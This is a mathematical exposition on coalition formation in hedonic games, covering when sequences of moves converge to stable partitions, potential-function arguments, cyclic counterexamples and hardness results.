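The grand coalition argument also applies to fractional games without negative values, because being alone is worth 0 and the average value of a coalition's members cannot be lower. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2018) use it in *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games* to show that these games always have a Nash stable partition. These games include *simple symmetric* fractional games, in which two players value each other at 1 if they are friends and 0 otherwise.

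This result shows only that a stable partition exists. Bilò and colleagues construct a simple symmetric game with 43 players in groups of 11, 21 and 11, where 12 players from the two smaller groups move one by one to the large group and then return one by one. Every move is the best available to the player who makes it, but the sequence ends at the starting partition, so the game has no potential of any kind. Cycles can occur even when the friendships form a bipartite graph, as they do here, meaning that the players fall into two types and are friends only with players of the other type.

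Bilò and colleagues conclude that independent players cannot reach a stable partition without some coordination. Their example does not prove this, because it shows only that one order of moves fails, and other orders might succeed.

Dividing by coalition size makes players affect each other unequally. Suppose player 2 is friends with players 1 and 3, who are not friends with each other. If player 2 joins players 1 and 3, player 1's utility rises from 0 to 1/3. If player 1 instead joins players 2 and 3, player 2's utility rises only from 1/2 to 2/3. An exact potential would require these increases to be equal.

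Dividing a player's total value for a coalition by the number of other members does not guarantee a potential for free moves. *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) gives a game of mutual friendships in which six players return to their starting partition after 12 moves, each the mover's unique best response.

A symmetric fractional game with negative values may have no Nash stable partition. In an example by Bilò and colleagues, player 2 values players 1 and 3 at 10 each and player 4 at 1, and they value player 2 by the same amounts. Players 1 and 3 dislike each other so much that they never stay together, and all other values are 0. Player 2 keeps moving between players 1 and 3, and player 4 keeps following.

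| Partition | Move | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| {1,2,4},{3} | player 2 joins 3 | 11/3 | 5 |
| {1,4},{2,3} | player 4 joins 2 and 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {1},{2,3,4} | player 2 joins 1 | 11/3 | 5 |
| {1,2},{3,4} | player 4 joins 1 and 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the players added values instead of averaging them, the partition {1,2,4},{3} would be stable, because player 2 would get 11 there and only 10 with player 3.

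The problem disappears if coalitions keep their sizes, as they do when players can only swap places, and do so only when both gain. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) reports an earlier proof that total utility is a potential for such swaps in both additively separable and fractional games. In a symmetric fractional game, the divisors stay fixed during a swap, so whatever utility a swapping player gains or loses from a coalition member, that member gains or loses too. Total utility therefore rises by twice the two swapping players' combined gain.

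## When do moves that need consent converge?

In symmetric games, moves that need consent always converge because free moves do. In other games, convergence can depend on who can veto a move and on the starting partition.

### When both coalitions have a veto

If neither the coalition a player leaves nor the one they join vetoes a move, the move raises the player's utility and lowers nobody's, so total utility rises. Total utility is therefore a potential function, so from any starting partition, these moves end in a contractually individually stable one. The earlier argument from Pareto optimality showed only that such a partition exists.

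Convergence requires no assumption about preferences. If players have only rankings, we can let a player's utility for a coalition be the number of coalitions the player ranks below it. Total utility is then a whole number between 0 and $n(2^{n-1}-1)$ that rises with every move, so ten players can make at most 5,110 moves.

If only members of the joined coalition can veto a move, the players left behind can lose more than everyone else gains. Total utility can then fall, so proving convergence to an individually stable partition requires a different argument. An improving move is *accepted* if it leaves no member of the joined coalition worse off.

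### When everyone ranks coalitions alike

Suppose every member of a coalition $S$ gets the same utility $f(S)$, as when the members split a profit equally. Such a game may have no Nash stable partition, but every sequence of accepted moves ends. To see why, list all the players' utilities from highest to lowest, and compare two lists by the first entry where they differ.

Let player $i$ make an accepted move from $B$ to $A$, and let $v = f(A \cup \{i\})$. Only the players left behind in $B$ can lose, and they had $f(B)$, which is less than $v$ because player $i$ gains. Everyone who had at least $v$ before the move therefore still has at least as much, and player $i$ rises to $v$, so the first change in the sorted list is an increase.

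For example, suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are together and get 4 each, while player 4 is alone and gets 0. Player 3 leaves to join player 4, and they get 5 each, while players 1 and 2 drop to 0. Total utility falls from 12 to 10, but the list rises from (4, 4, 4, 0) to (5, 5, 0, 0).

The proof relies on consent to ensure that no member of $A$ loses. Suppose two players get 5 each as a pair, a third gets 0 alone, and all three would get 2 each together. If the third player could join without consent, the list would fall from (5, 5, 0) to (2, 2, 2).

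The list also rises when a group leaves to form a coalition that all its members prefer, because the players left behind had less than the members of the new coalition now get. These games therefore always have a core partition. In *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, Brandt and colleagues credit Caskurlu and Kizilkaya with this potential and point out that it also applies to individual stability.

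Moves that need consent also converge in some games where players only approve or disapprove of each coalition. Suppose the players rank coalitions the same way, but each has its own threshold for approval. A player moves only if it disapproves of its current coalition, so its threshold must be higher than that of any companion who approves of that coalition. Accepted moves therefore end, because each one satisfies a player with a higher threshold than anyone the move disappoints.

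If such players start in the grand coalition, accepted moves end even without a common ranking. Brandt and colleagues attribute this result to Boehmer and Elkind. Every player who leaves the grand coalition moves to a coalition it approves of, and later newcomers need its consent. The player therefore never wants to move again, and the players make at most $n$ moves in total.

### Anonymous games with a favorite size

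Preferences in an anonymous game are *single-peaked* if each player has a favorite coalition size and, on each side of it, prefers sizes closer to it. For example, a player whose favorite size is 4 prefers 3 to 2 and 5 to 6, but may rank 3 and 5 in either order.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that these games have an individually stable partition by constructing one. They start with everyone alone and make accepted moves in a particular order. The resulting partition is also weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning no other partition makes every player strictly better off.

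The order of moves affects the outcome. Suppose four of six players rank the sizes 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, 6 from best to worst, and the other two rank them 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. If the players with the largest favorite size gather first, the four form one coalition and the other two form a pair, so everyone gets their favorite size. But the players could also form two groups of three, each with two players who want a group of four and one who wants a pair. The member who wants a pair would veto anyone trying to join their group, and no player would rather be alone. This partition is therefore individually stable, although all six players would prefer the first one.

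Brandt and colleagues prove that accepted moves end in every order and from every starting partition. Suppose instead that the moves could cycle. Among all the coalitions that some player leaves during the cycle, let $C$ be a smallest one, and let $d$ be a player who leaves it. The proof shows that the players in $C \setminus \{d\}$ can never be in $C$ again:

1. Nobody leaves $C \setminus \{d\}$, because it is smaller than $C$. For $C$ to form again, some player $x$ must therefore join it.
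2. Player $x$ comes from a coalition $C'$ that is at least as large as $C$. Since $x$ gains by joining a coalition that then has the size of $C$, $C'$ must be strictly larger. Player $x$'s favorite size is therefore smaller than $|C'|$, and no size above $|C'|$ is better for $x$ than $|C'|$.
3. Player $x$ can never return to a coalition as large as $C'$. Its own moves make it better off, and it vetoes newcomers who would make it worse off. Departures can shrink its coalition, but $x$ prefers every size from $|C|$ up to the current one to $|C'|$. If its coalition becomes smaller than $C$, nobody leaves until it has grown back to the size of $C$.

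In a cycle, $x$ would have to return to $C'$, so no cycle exists.

Brandt and colleagues also show that there are at most on the order of $n^3$ moves if players are never indifferent between two coalition sizes. Their proof links two potentials. Call a move *upward* if the mover ends up in a larger coalition than before, and *downward* if in a smaller one.

The first potential uses what the moves imply about favorite sizes to give each player a number that always stays below its favorite size. When a coalition grows from $t-1$ to $t$ members, the members who accept the newcomer must have favorite sizes of at least $t$, so their numbers become $t-1$. A player who moves upward from a coalition of size $s$ must have a favorite size above $s$, so its number becomes $s$. Coalitions also have numbers, because the last player to join may have gone past its favorite size and may later move back down.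 With suitable rules for departures, the sum of all these numbers rises with every upward move, never falls, and never exceeds $n^2$, so the players make at most $n^2$ upward moves.

The second potential is the number of pairs of players who share a coalition. An upward move raises it by at most $n-1$, and a downward move lowers it by at least 1. Since the number of pairs starts at no more than $n(n-1)/2$ and can't fall below 0, there are at most

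$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + n^2(n-1) \le n^3$$

downward moves.

Single-peakedness is essential to these results, since other anonymous games may have no individually stable partition at all.

### Fractional and diversity games when everyone starts alone

In simple symmetric fractional games, friendship is mutual and each player wants friends to make up a large share of their group. Moves that need no consent can cycle in these games, but Brandt and colleagues prove that moves that need consent eventually stop if everyone starts alone.

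The starting partition matters because it ensures that every coalition consists entirely of mutual friends. A player who shares a coalition only with friends vetoes any non-friend, who would lower its average. A player who is alone has no reason to object, but a non-friend has no reason to join it. In a coalition of $s$ mutual friends, each player has utility $(s-1)/s$, so a player gains by moving only if its new coalition, once it has joined, is larger than its old one. Each move therefore adds at least one to the number of pairs who share a coalition, so there are at most $n(n-1)/2$ moves. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether accepted moves also end from every other starting partition.

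Friendships can also be one-way, meaning that if player 1 likes player 2, then player 2 doesn't like player 1. In this case, if everyone starts alone, accepted moves are guaranteed to end if and only if the friendships contain no cycle, such as 1 liking 2, 2 liking 3 and 3 liking 1.

To see why moves end when friendships form no cycle, we number the players so that each likes only players with higher numbers. In every coalition that forms, the highest-numbered member likes nobody. Every other member likes someone, so it accepts only a newcomer it likes. Because friendship is one-way, the newcomer likes none of these members back. It can like only the highest-numbered member, so it gets $1/t$ in a coalition of size $t$.

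We now list the highest-numbered member of each coalition in descending order. The list falls whenever one of these players leaves its coalition, and stays the same when any other player moves. In the second case, the player's utility in its old coalition of size $s$ was at least $1/s$, so it gains only if the new coalition is smaller, and the number of pairs who share a coalition falls. Every move therefore lowers the list, or leaves it unchanged and lowers the number of pairs, so the moves cannot cycle.

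In diversity games with red and blue players, accepted moves end under four conditions:

- Everyone starts alone.
- Nobody is indifferent between two different shares of red players.
- Preferences over the red share are single-peaked.
- Nobody joins a coalition made up entirely of its own color.

The last condition costs the mover nothing, because being alone gives it the same red share.

Under these conditions, no coalition ever contains two players of each color. Suppose a red player and a blue player are together and a second blue player joins, which lowers the red share from 1/2 to 1/3. The red player must prefer 1/3, since it accepted the newcomer. A second red player would return the share to 1/2, so the first would veto the move. More generally, if a coalition has one red player and several blue ones, adding a second red player would undo at least the last change in the red share that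 the first one accepted.

A coalition of $k+1$ players with both colors therefore has a red share of either $k/(k+1)$ or $1/(k+1)$, depending on which color has only one member. Brandt and colleagues use this link between share and size to turn the game into a single-peaked anonymous game, where every sequence of moves must end. If any one of the four conditions is missing, moves can cycle, even though every diversity game has an individually stable partition.

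### The Deviation Lemma

The number of pairs who share a coalition also helps in additively separable games without symmetry. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022), in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, prove a general identity called the Deviation Lemma. Suppose players make $k$ moves that lead from $\pi_0$ through $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ to $\pi_k$, and let $i_j$ be the player who makes move $j$. Then

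$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl(|\pi_j(i_j)| - |\pi_{j-1}(i_j)|\bigr) = \frac12 \sum_{i \in N} \bigl(|\pi_k(i)| - |\pi_0(i)|\bigr).$$

The left side is the sum of the changes in the movers' coalition sizes. The right side depends only on the first and last partitions, not on the number of moves between them.

To prove the identity, let $P(\pi)$ be the number of pairs who share a coalition in $\pi$. A player who leaves a coalition of size $s$ parts from $s-1$ companions, and a player who ends up in a coalition of size $t$ gains $t-1$ new ones. The move therefore changes $P$ by $t-s$, which is exactly the change in the mover's coalition size. Adding up all the moves gives $P(\pi_k) - P(\pi_0)$. Each player has $|\pi(i)|-1$ companions, and adding these up over all players counts each pair twice, so

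$$P(\pi) = \frac12 \sum_{i \in N} \bigl(|\pi(i)|-1\bigr).$$

Substituting this for both partitions gives the right side of the identity. The proof does not use preferences, so the identity holds whether or not the moves are improvements. Since $P$ is always between 0 and $n(n-1)/2$, the sum of the size changes lies between $-n(n-1)/2$ and $n(n-1)/2$, however many moves there are.

In one four-player game, players 1, 2 and 4 value player 3 at −1, player 4 also values player 2 at −1, and all other values are 1. Starting from the grand coalition, the players can make three accepted moves, each of which raises the mover's utility by 1.

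| Move | Resulting partition | Change in size for the mover | Pairs together | Total utility | Total utility minus pairs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| start | {1,2,3,4} | | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| player 4 goes off alone | {1,2,3},{4} | −3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| player 1 joins 4 | {1,4},{2,3} | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| player 2 goes off alone | {1,4},{2},{3} | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The size changes add up to −5, which is half the change in the sum of the players' coalition sizes, from 16 at the start to 6 at the end. The last partition is individually stable. Player 2 would like to join players 1 and 4, but player 4 would veto this, and nobody would accept player 3.

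Total utility falls with the first move and then stays the same, so it is not a potential function. But the value in the last column rises by 1 with every move.

### Games with one nonnegative value

The same method works in every additively separable game in which at most one value is nonnegative. If all values are negative, nobody accepts a newcomer, so players can only leave to be alone, and each does so at most once. Otherwise, let $x$ be the nonnegative value, let $-y$ be the lowest negative value, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gain any player can make.

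Suppose a player makes an accepted move from a coalition of size $s$ to one that then has size $t$. The mover gains at least $\Delta$. Everyone in the joined coalition must value the newcomer at $x$, so these $t-1$ players gain a total of $x(t-1)$. The $s-1$ players left behind lose at most $x$ each. If $\Phi$ is total utility, then

$$\Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi) \ge \Delta + x(t-s).$$

Total utility can therefore fall when the mover's new coalition is smaller than its old one. Over $k$ moves, however, the Deviation Lemma limits the combined effect of the size changes, so that

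$$\Phi(\pi_k) - \Phi(\pi_0) \ge k\Delta - x\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Total utility is always between $-yn(n-1)$ and $xn(n-1)$, which gives the bound

$$k \le \frac{(3x+2y)\,n(n-1)}{2\Delta}.$$

Brandt and colleagues describe total utility as a potential function that may fall in some rounds. We can also turn it into an ordinary potential by subtracting $x$ for every pair of players who share a coalition. Each accepted move changes $P$ by $t-s$, so $\Phi - xP$ rises by at least $\Delta$, as the last column of the table illustrates for $x = 1$.

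The result covers games in which each player divides the others into friends and enemies. A friend is worth 1 and an enemy −1 if they matter equally, $n$ and −1 if friends matter much more, or 1 and $-n$ if enemies do. In all three cases, the bound grows no faster than $n^3$. Without the veto, deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete in each class.

Allowing a second nonnegative value can prevent convergence. In the earlier game where three players in a circle each value the next one at 1 and the other at 0, moves can go on forever. Requiring consent would not stop them, because each player who is joined is indifferent to the newcomer.

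A similar argument applies if only the coalition that a player leaves can veto the move. Suppose at most one value is nonpositive, and call it $-y$. Everyone who lets the player leave must value that player at $-y$, so those left behind gain a total of $y(s-1)$, while the members of the joined coalition lose at most $y(t-1)$ in total. Total utility plus $yP$ therefore rises with every permitted move.

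### When a majority is enough

Brandt and colleagues also apply the lemma to majority votes. If the game has at most two different values, every sequence of improving moves ends when each move must pass a joint vote of both affected coalitions.

The main case is when the values are $x > 0$ and $-y < 0$. In the joined coalition, members who like the mover gain $x$ and the others lose $y$, while in the abandoned coalition the reverse happens. Let $p$ be the number of players who like the mover in the joined coalition minus the number who like it in the abandoned one, and let $q$ be the same difference for players who dislike it. Winning the vote means that $p \ge q$. Since $p + q = t-s$, the other players' combined change in utility is

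$$xp - yq \ge \frac{x-y}{2}\,(t-s).$$

Total utility minus $\tfrac12(x-y)P$ is therefore a potential function. If friends and enemies count equally ($x = y$), total utility itself rises with every move. The result also covers moves that need a majority in each coalition separately, because a move that passes both votes also passes the joint vote.

If only the coalition a player leaves or only the one it joins votes, convergence depends on how players value friends and enemies. When an enemy is worth $-n$ and a friend $1$, there may be no stable partition, whichever coalition votes. When a friend is worth $n$ and an enemy $-1$, play always converges within $n$ moves if the joined coalition votes and the players start in the grand coalition. A player leaves the grand coalition only if it has no friends among those still there. It therefore never wants to return, and it votes against anyone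 who leaves later and tries to join it.

### When only connected groups can form

Sometimes players can work together only if they are in contact, either directly or through other members of the group. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) models this with a graph that links players in direct contact, and allows only connected coalitions.

Their example is a parliament with a left, a center and a right party, in which the left and right can't form a coalition without the center. The left values the center at 1 and the right at −2. The center values the left at 2 and the right at 0, and the right values the center at 2 and the left at 0. If the left and center govern together, the right would gain by joining them, but the left's utility would fall from 1 to −1, so the left vetoes the move. This partition is individually stable, but no partition in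 this game is Nash stable.

Igarashi and Elkind prove that an individually stable partition exists for all preferences if and only if the graph has no cycle. In that case, an algorithm can find such a partition efficiently. It chooses one player as the root of each connected part of the graph and works from the outermost players toward the root. Each player in turn chooses between being alone and joining a coalition formed by the players directly below it, if its members accept. Players directly below the resulting coalition may then join if they gain and all its members agree.

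When the center is the root of the parliament's graph, the left and right parties start alone. Both would accept the center, which chooses to join the left. The left then refuses to let the right join. If the graph has a cycle, then for some preferences no individually stable partition exists. One example is three players who are all in contact and have the preferences of the earlier three-player game, where everyone likes pairs.

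This algorithm controls the order of the moves, so it does not show that players will reach a stable partition whatever order they move in. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues, 2024) studies when they will. In its model, when a player leaves a coalition, the remaining players stay together only if they are still connected in the graph, so a departure can split the coalition.

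The table shows when sequences of accepted moves always end for several classes of preferences on stars, paths and trees. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, and in a path, the players form a line. A tree is a connected graph without cycles.

| Preferences | Star | Path | Any tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | no | no | no |
| no coalition is worse than being alone | yes | only from at most three coalitions | no |
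| a larger coalition is never worse | yes | yes | no |
| values add up, none is negative, and only neighbors can have positive value | yes | yes | yes |

The result for stars has a short proof. Only the central player's coalition can have more than one member, so an outer player can only join it or be alone. If no coalition is worse than being alone, no outer player gains by leaving. The central player can also veto newcomers, so its utility never falls. It can move only by joining an outer player who is alone, and each move makes it strictly better off, so it never returns to the same pair. It therefore moves at most $n-1$ times. Between these moves, at most $n-1$ outer players can join it, so there are fewer than $n^2$ moves in total.

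The same proof works for unrestricted preferences if every player likes the starting partition at least as much as being alone. Consent then ensures that no later move makes a player worse off than it would be alone.

On a path where larger coalitions are never worse, nobody vetoes a newcomer, so all improving moves are accepted. These moves cannot cycle. Suppose they did, and some player at the right end of its coalition joined the next coalition to the right. Fanelli and colleagues show that this player can return only if the player at the right end of that next coalition also moves right in the meantime. The same argument applies to that player, and so on along the path, until the last player on the path would have to move right, where there is no coalition to join.

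On a general tree, moves can cycle even if all values are nonnegative, because players may value others they are not directly linked to. If players value only their neighbors, a player who joins a coalition gets the value it assigns to its one neighbor there. Unless that neighbor leaves, the player's next move must be to a neighbor it values more. A player can therefore make at most as many moves as it has neighbors before one of them leaves it.

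A neighbor that leaves must have moved toward a player farther out in the tree. How often it can do this depends on how often players still farther out leave it. A player at a tip of the tree has only one neighbor, so it can't leave that neighbor for another. Fanelli and colleagues work back from the tips to get a finite limit on the number of moves each player can make. The argument works only if the graph is a tree. The players in the three-player circle above form a triangle and value only their neighbors, yet their accepted moves can go on forever.

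## What happens when there is no potential?

The smallest hedonic game without a Nash stable partition has two players. Bob values Alice at 1, and Alice values Bob at −1. Bob gains 1 by joining Alice when they are apart, and Alice gains 1 by leaving when they are together. These are the only two partitions, so the players alternate between them forever. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) calls this situation "run-and-chase".

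Total utility is not a potential here, because each move raises the mover's utility by 1 and lowers the other player's by 1, leaving the total at 0. No other function can be a potential either. It would have to rise when Bob joins Alice and rise again when she leaves, but her leaving restores the first partition, so the function returns to its original value.

Alice and Bob stop moving if one can veto the other's move. If joining requires consent, Alice refuses Bob and they stay apart. If leaving requires consent, Bob refuses to let Alice go and they stay together.

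### Three kinds of failure

Without a potential, three different things can go wrong:

- The game has no stable partition, as in run-and-chase without vetoes.
- A stable partition exists, but from some starting partitions no sequence of permitted moves reaches one.
- The players can reach a stable partition, but they can also go round in a cycle.

Coordination helps only in the third case, where someone who chose the order of moves could steer the players to a stable partition.

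The earlier three-player game shows how the last two failures differ. The players are arranged in a circle, and each values the next player at 1 and the other at 0. Suppose joining requires consent and the players start from {1,2},{3}.

If players add values, they can cycle forever, but player 3 can also end the moves by joining the pair.

If players average values, the grand coalition is still stable. Player 3 would gain 1/3 by joining the pair, but player 1 vetoes the move because its value would drop from 1/2 to 1/3. The only accepted move is for player 2 to join player 3, which leads to the same situation with the roles rotated. Brandt and colleagues point out that the players therefore never reach the grand coalition unless they start there. The consent rule blocks the only way to stability here, since without the veto player 3 could join and the moves could end.

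### Five players in a circle

Run-and-chase has a stable partition if players need consent to join a group, but some additively separable games still have none, as Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed in 2002. The circle of five players described earlier is one such game. Each player values the player before it at 2, the player after it at 1 and the other two at −4.

A player who shares a coalition with a non-neighbor gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and would rather be alone. Any three of the five players include two who are not neighbors, so a stable partition can contain only single players and pairs of neighbors. Five is odd, so at least one player, $i$, is alone. If player $i+1$ is also alone, the two gain by pairing up. Otherwise player $i+1$ is with player $i+2$, whom it values at 1, and it gains by joining player $i$, whom it values at 2. Player $i$ accepts because it values player $i+1$ at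 1. Therefore, no partition is individually stable.

| Partition | Next move |
|---|---|
| {1,2},{3,4},{5} | player 1 joins 5 |
| {1,5},{2},{3,4} | player 3 joins 2 |
| {1,5},{2,3},{4} | player 5 joins 4 |
| {1},{2,3},{4,5} | player 2 joins 1 |
| {1,2},{3},{4,5} | player 4 joins 3 |

The fifth move restores the first partition. At each step only one player has an improving move. The mover gains 1, the player it joins gains 1, and the player it leaves loses 2, so total utility stays at 6.

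With six players in the circle, the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} is Nash stable. Nobody is alone, and joining another pair would mean sharing a coalition with a non-neighbor.

When entry to a group is decided by majority vote, there may be no stable partition, even with only four players. In an example by Brandt and colleagues, player 1 values player 2 at −4, player 3 values player 4 at −4, and all other values are 1. Player 1 won't stay with player 2, and player 3 won't stay with player 4, so player 1 can have at most one companion. If it has one, player 2 gains by joining them. Player 1 votes against and the companion votes in favor, and a tie is enough to let player 2 in. In a stable partition, player 1 must therefore be alone, and by the same reasoning so must player 3. But then player 1 gains by joining player 3, who votes in favor.

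### Anonymous and fractional games

Players can also fail to reach a stable partition when they care only about the size of their coalition. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's example of an anonymous game without an individually stable partition had 63 players. Brandt and colleagues found one with 15. In the table, sizes missing from a player's list are worse for that player than those on it.

| Players | Coalition sizes, from best to worst |
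|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 13, 12, 1 |
| 2 | 13, 3, 2, 1, 12 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 to 15 | 13, 12, 15, 14, 11, 10, 9, …, 1 |

Players 5 to 15 want a large group, and in any stable partition all eleven would have to be together in one group $B$. Players 3 and 4 avoid groups of more than three and would also have to be together. Some of the partitions that meet these conditions leave player 1 or 2 a simple improvement, such as when one of them is alone and can join the other in $B$. Ruling these out leaves only six partitions, and each of them allows an accepted move to the next.

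| Partition | Next move | Mover's coalition size |
|---|---|---:|
| {1,2},{3,4},B | player 2 joins 3 and 4 | 2 → 3 |
| {1},{2,3,4},B | player 1 joins B | 1 → 12 |
| {2,3,4},B∪{1} | player 2 joins B and 1 | 3 → 13 |
| {3,4},B∪{1,2} | player 1 joins 3 and 4 | 13 → 3 |
| {1,3,4},B∪{2} | player 2 goes off alone | 12 → 1 |
| {2},{1,3,4},B | player 1 joins 2 | 3 → 2 |

Here too, one player chases another. Player 2 likes the large group only when player 1 is also in it, bringing its size to 13, but player 1 would then rather join players 3 and 4. The preferences are not single-peaked in the natural order of sizes. For example, player 1 likes size 2 best but prefers 13 to 12. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that every anonymous game with fewer than 15 players has an individually stable partition.

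Researchers did not know whether every symmetric fractional game has an individually stable partition until Brandt and colleagues used a computer to find the values for a 15-player game without one. The players form five triangles arranged in a circle. They value others in their own and neighboring triangles at between 171 and 436, and everyone else at −2251, so players from triangles that are not neighbors never share a coalition.

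Suppose two neighboring triangles form one coalition and the other three triangles are separate coalitions. The three members of the front triangle then leave, one by one, for the next triangle around the circle.

| Mover | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---:|---:|
| first member | 223 | 228 |
| second member | 159.6 | 171.6 |
| third member | 168 | 173 |

After three moves, the partition is the same except shifted by one triangle. The members of the triangle that a player joins accept the newcomer, because under averaging a newcomer harms only those who value it below their current utility. Several members value a newcomer at exactly their current utility. If the players added values instead of averaging them, the symmetry would give the game a potential and the moves would end.

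### Stable partitions that the moves miss

Every diversity game has an individually stable partition, and Boehmer and Elkind's extensive simulations had suggested that moves usually reach one. Brandt and colleagues give a ten-player game in which moves from some starting partition never do.

Eight of the ten players stay in three fixed groups. $C_1$ has two red players, $C_2$ has one red and three blue, and $C_3$ has two blue. The other two players, a red player $r$ and a blue player $b$, move among these groups and rank them by their share of red players. From best to worst, $r$ ranks the shares 3/4, 2/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1, and $b$ ranks them 1/4, 1/5, 3/4, 2/3, 0.

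| Group of r | Group of b | Next move | Red share for the mover |
|---|---|---|---:|
| C₁ | C₁ | b joins C₂ | 3/4 → 1/5 |
| C₁ | C₂ | r joins C₃ | 1 → 1/3 |
| C₃ | C₂ | b joins C₃ | 1/5 → 1/4 |
| C₃ | C₃ | r joins C₂ | 1/4 → 2/5 |
| C₂ | C₃ | b joins C₁ | 0 → 2/3 |
| C₂ | C₁ | r joins C₁ | 2/5 → 3/4 |

The sixth move restores the first situation. At each step only one move is accepted, so no order of moves could lead the players to a stable partition.

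The failure is milder in another of their diversity games, which has 26 players with single-peaked preferences without ties. Four of the players can move in a cycle, but from some of the partitions in that cycle, other moves lead to a stable partition. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether such a path always exists in diversity games with these preferences.

The same happens in anonymous games. The six-step cycle in the 15-player game also works with only seven players, if players 5, 6 and 7 form the large group and sizes 4 and 5 replace 12 and 13. This smaller game has an individually stable partition, {1},{2,4,7},{3,5,6}. Players can still reach the cycle from either the singleton partition or the grand coalition, so starting from a natural partition does not guarantee that they will reach a stable one.

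### How hard is it to tell whether a stable partition exists?

Sung and Dimitrov proved in 2010 that deciding whether an additively separable game has a Nash stable partition is NP-complete. Their proof uses games with four different positive values and one negative value. Brandt and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete with only one positive and one negative value, for example 1 and −1.

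The proof turns a puzzle called exact cover into a game. The puzzle starts with a collection of three-element sets, and the goal is to choose some of them so that each element is in exactly one chosen set. For example, if the elements are 1 to 6 and the sets are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and third sets are a solution.

The game has the following players:

- For each set, there are four players who all like one another. One represents the set, and the other three are copies of its elements.
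- An element that occurs in $k$ sets has $k$ copies, so the game adds $k-1$ "fillers" for it. A filler and any copy of its element like each other.
- One last player, $c$, dislikes everyone, but all the fillers like $c$.

All other values are negative. Player $c$ will stay in a coalition only if it is alone. A filler who gets less than the value of one friend would join $c$, and $c$ would then leave, repeating the run-and-chase pattern. To prevent this, each filler must be with a copy of its element. That uses up all but one copy of each element, and the remaining copies must form complete groups with their set players. Together, the sets of these groups then contain each element exactly once.

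In the example, elements 3, 4 and 5 have one filler each. These fillers pair up with the three copies from the set {3,4,5}, while the groups for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} stay whole. If the third set were {2,5,6}, the puzzle would have no solution and the game would have no Nash stable partition. A fast method for deciding whether a stable partition exists would therefore also solve exact cover, which is NP-complete.

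This proof works whenever players dislike enemies at least as much as they like friends, and a variant covers games in which a friend is worth $n$ and an enemy −1. Brandt and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for every pair of one positive and one negative value.

Predicting where the moves lead can be hard even when a stable partition is easy to identify. In a symmetric fractional game without negative values, the grand coalition is always stable, but Brandt and colleagues prove that deciding whether some sequence of accepted moves from the singleton partition reaches a stable partition is NP-hard. Deciding whether every sequence from a given starting partition ends is coNP-hard, at least as hard as showing that a puzzle like exact cover has no solution. Both questions are also hard for anonymous games and diversity games, even if players are never indifferent between different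 sizes or shares.

### One game without a stable partition is enough

Researchers often prove such results by taking a small game without a stable partition and building a larger game around it. In 2025 Zech and Bullinger proved that finding the small game is enough for three classes of games: additively separable, fractional and modified fractional. Suppose one of these classes contains a game without a stable partition under some rule for moves. Then, for that class, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves from a given start reaches a stable partition, and coNP-hard to decide whether every sequence ends.

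The theorem covers many rules for moves. Each rule must allow only improving moves, including every improving move that harms nobody. It may depend on how much the affected players gain or lose, but not on who they are. If it allows a move, it must also allow any move that is at least as good for the players involved, under a precise definition that also accounts for coalition sizes.

The proof again uses exact cover, this time in a version where there are $3h$ elements and a solution consists of $h$ sets. The larger game keeps a player $\gamma$ in place unless the puzzle has a solution:

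1. A player for each set starts in a coalition with a player $\alpha$. Another player, $\beta$, values $\alpha$ highly but dislikes the set players, so it stays with $\gamma$.
2. Players who represent the elements can gather around $h$ other players. A set player leaves $\alpha$ only to join a group that contains exactly its three elements.
3. Only when $h$ set players have left does $\beta$ gain by joining $\alpha$. This requires $h$ sets that together contain each element once.
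4. When $\beta$ leaves, $\gamma$ is alone and can start to interact with the small game.

When the question is whether every sequence of moves ends, $\gamma$ is a player whose presence makes cycles possible in the small game. We can find such a player by starting with a game that has no stable partition and removing players one at a time until moves that start with everyone alone always end. The last player removed can serve as $\gamma$.

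In the circle of five players, for example, removing player 5 leaves the other four in a line. Player 2 can join player 1, whom it likes best, and then neither wants to leave, so accepted moves from the singleton partition end. If player 5 also starts alone and can move, the moves never end. The larger game can therefore cycle exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

To address whether some sequence of moves reaches a stable partition, Zech and Bullinger start with a small game whose moves must cycle and attach a copy of the construction to each of its coalitions. If the puzzle has a solution, the players in the role of $\gamma$ become free, join those coalitions and stop the cycle; otherwise, the small game cycles forever.

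Zech and Bullinger apply the theorem to all voting rules with an exit quota and an entry quota. Both questions are hard for every pair of quotas except the one that gives every affected player a veto.

### How often do random games fail?

Hardness results concern worst cases, and their proofs use carefully constructed games. Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) study typical cases instead in *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*. They draw each value $v_i(j)$ in an additively separable game independently from the same distribution, and ask how likely a stable partition is to exist as the number of players grows.

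If the values are uniformly distributed with a positive average, the grand coalition is almost certain to be Nash stable in a large game, because each player's utility is a sum of many values that are positive on average.

Contractual Nash stability is even easier to achieve. Suppose each value is positive with probability $\varepsilon > 0$. In the grand coalition, a player can't leave if at least one companion values it positively. The probability that this holds for all $n$ players is

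$$\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\bigr)^n,$$

which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With 20 players and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, it is already above 0.9999. But if the values are spread evenly around 0, about half of these players would rather be alone, and only the vetoes keep them there.

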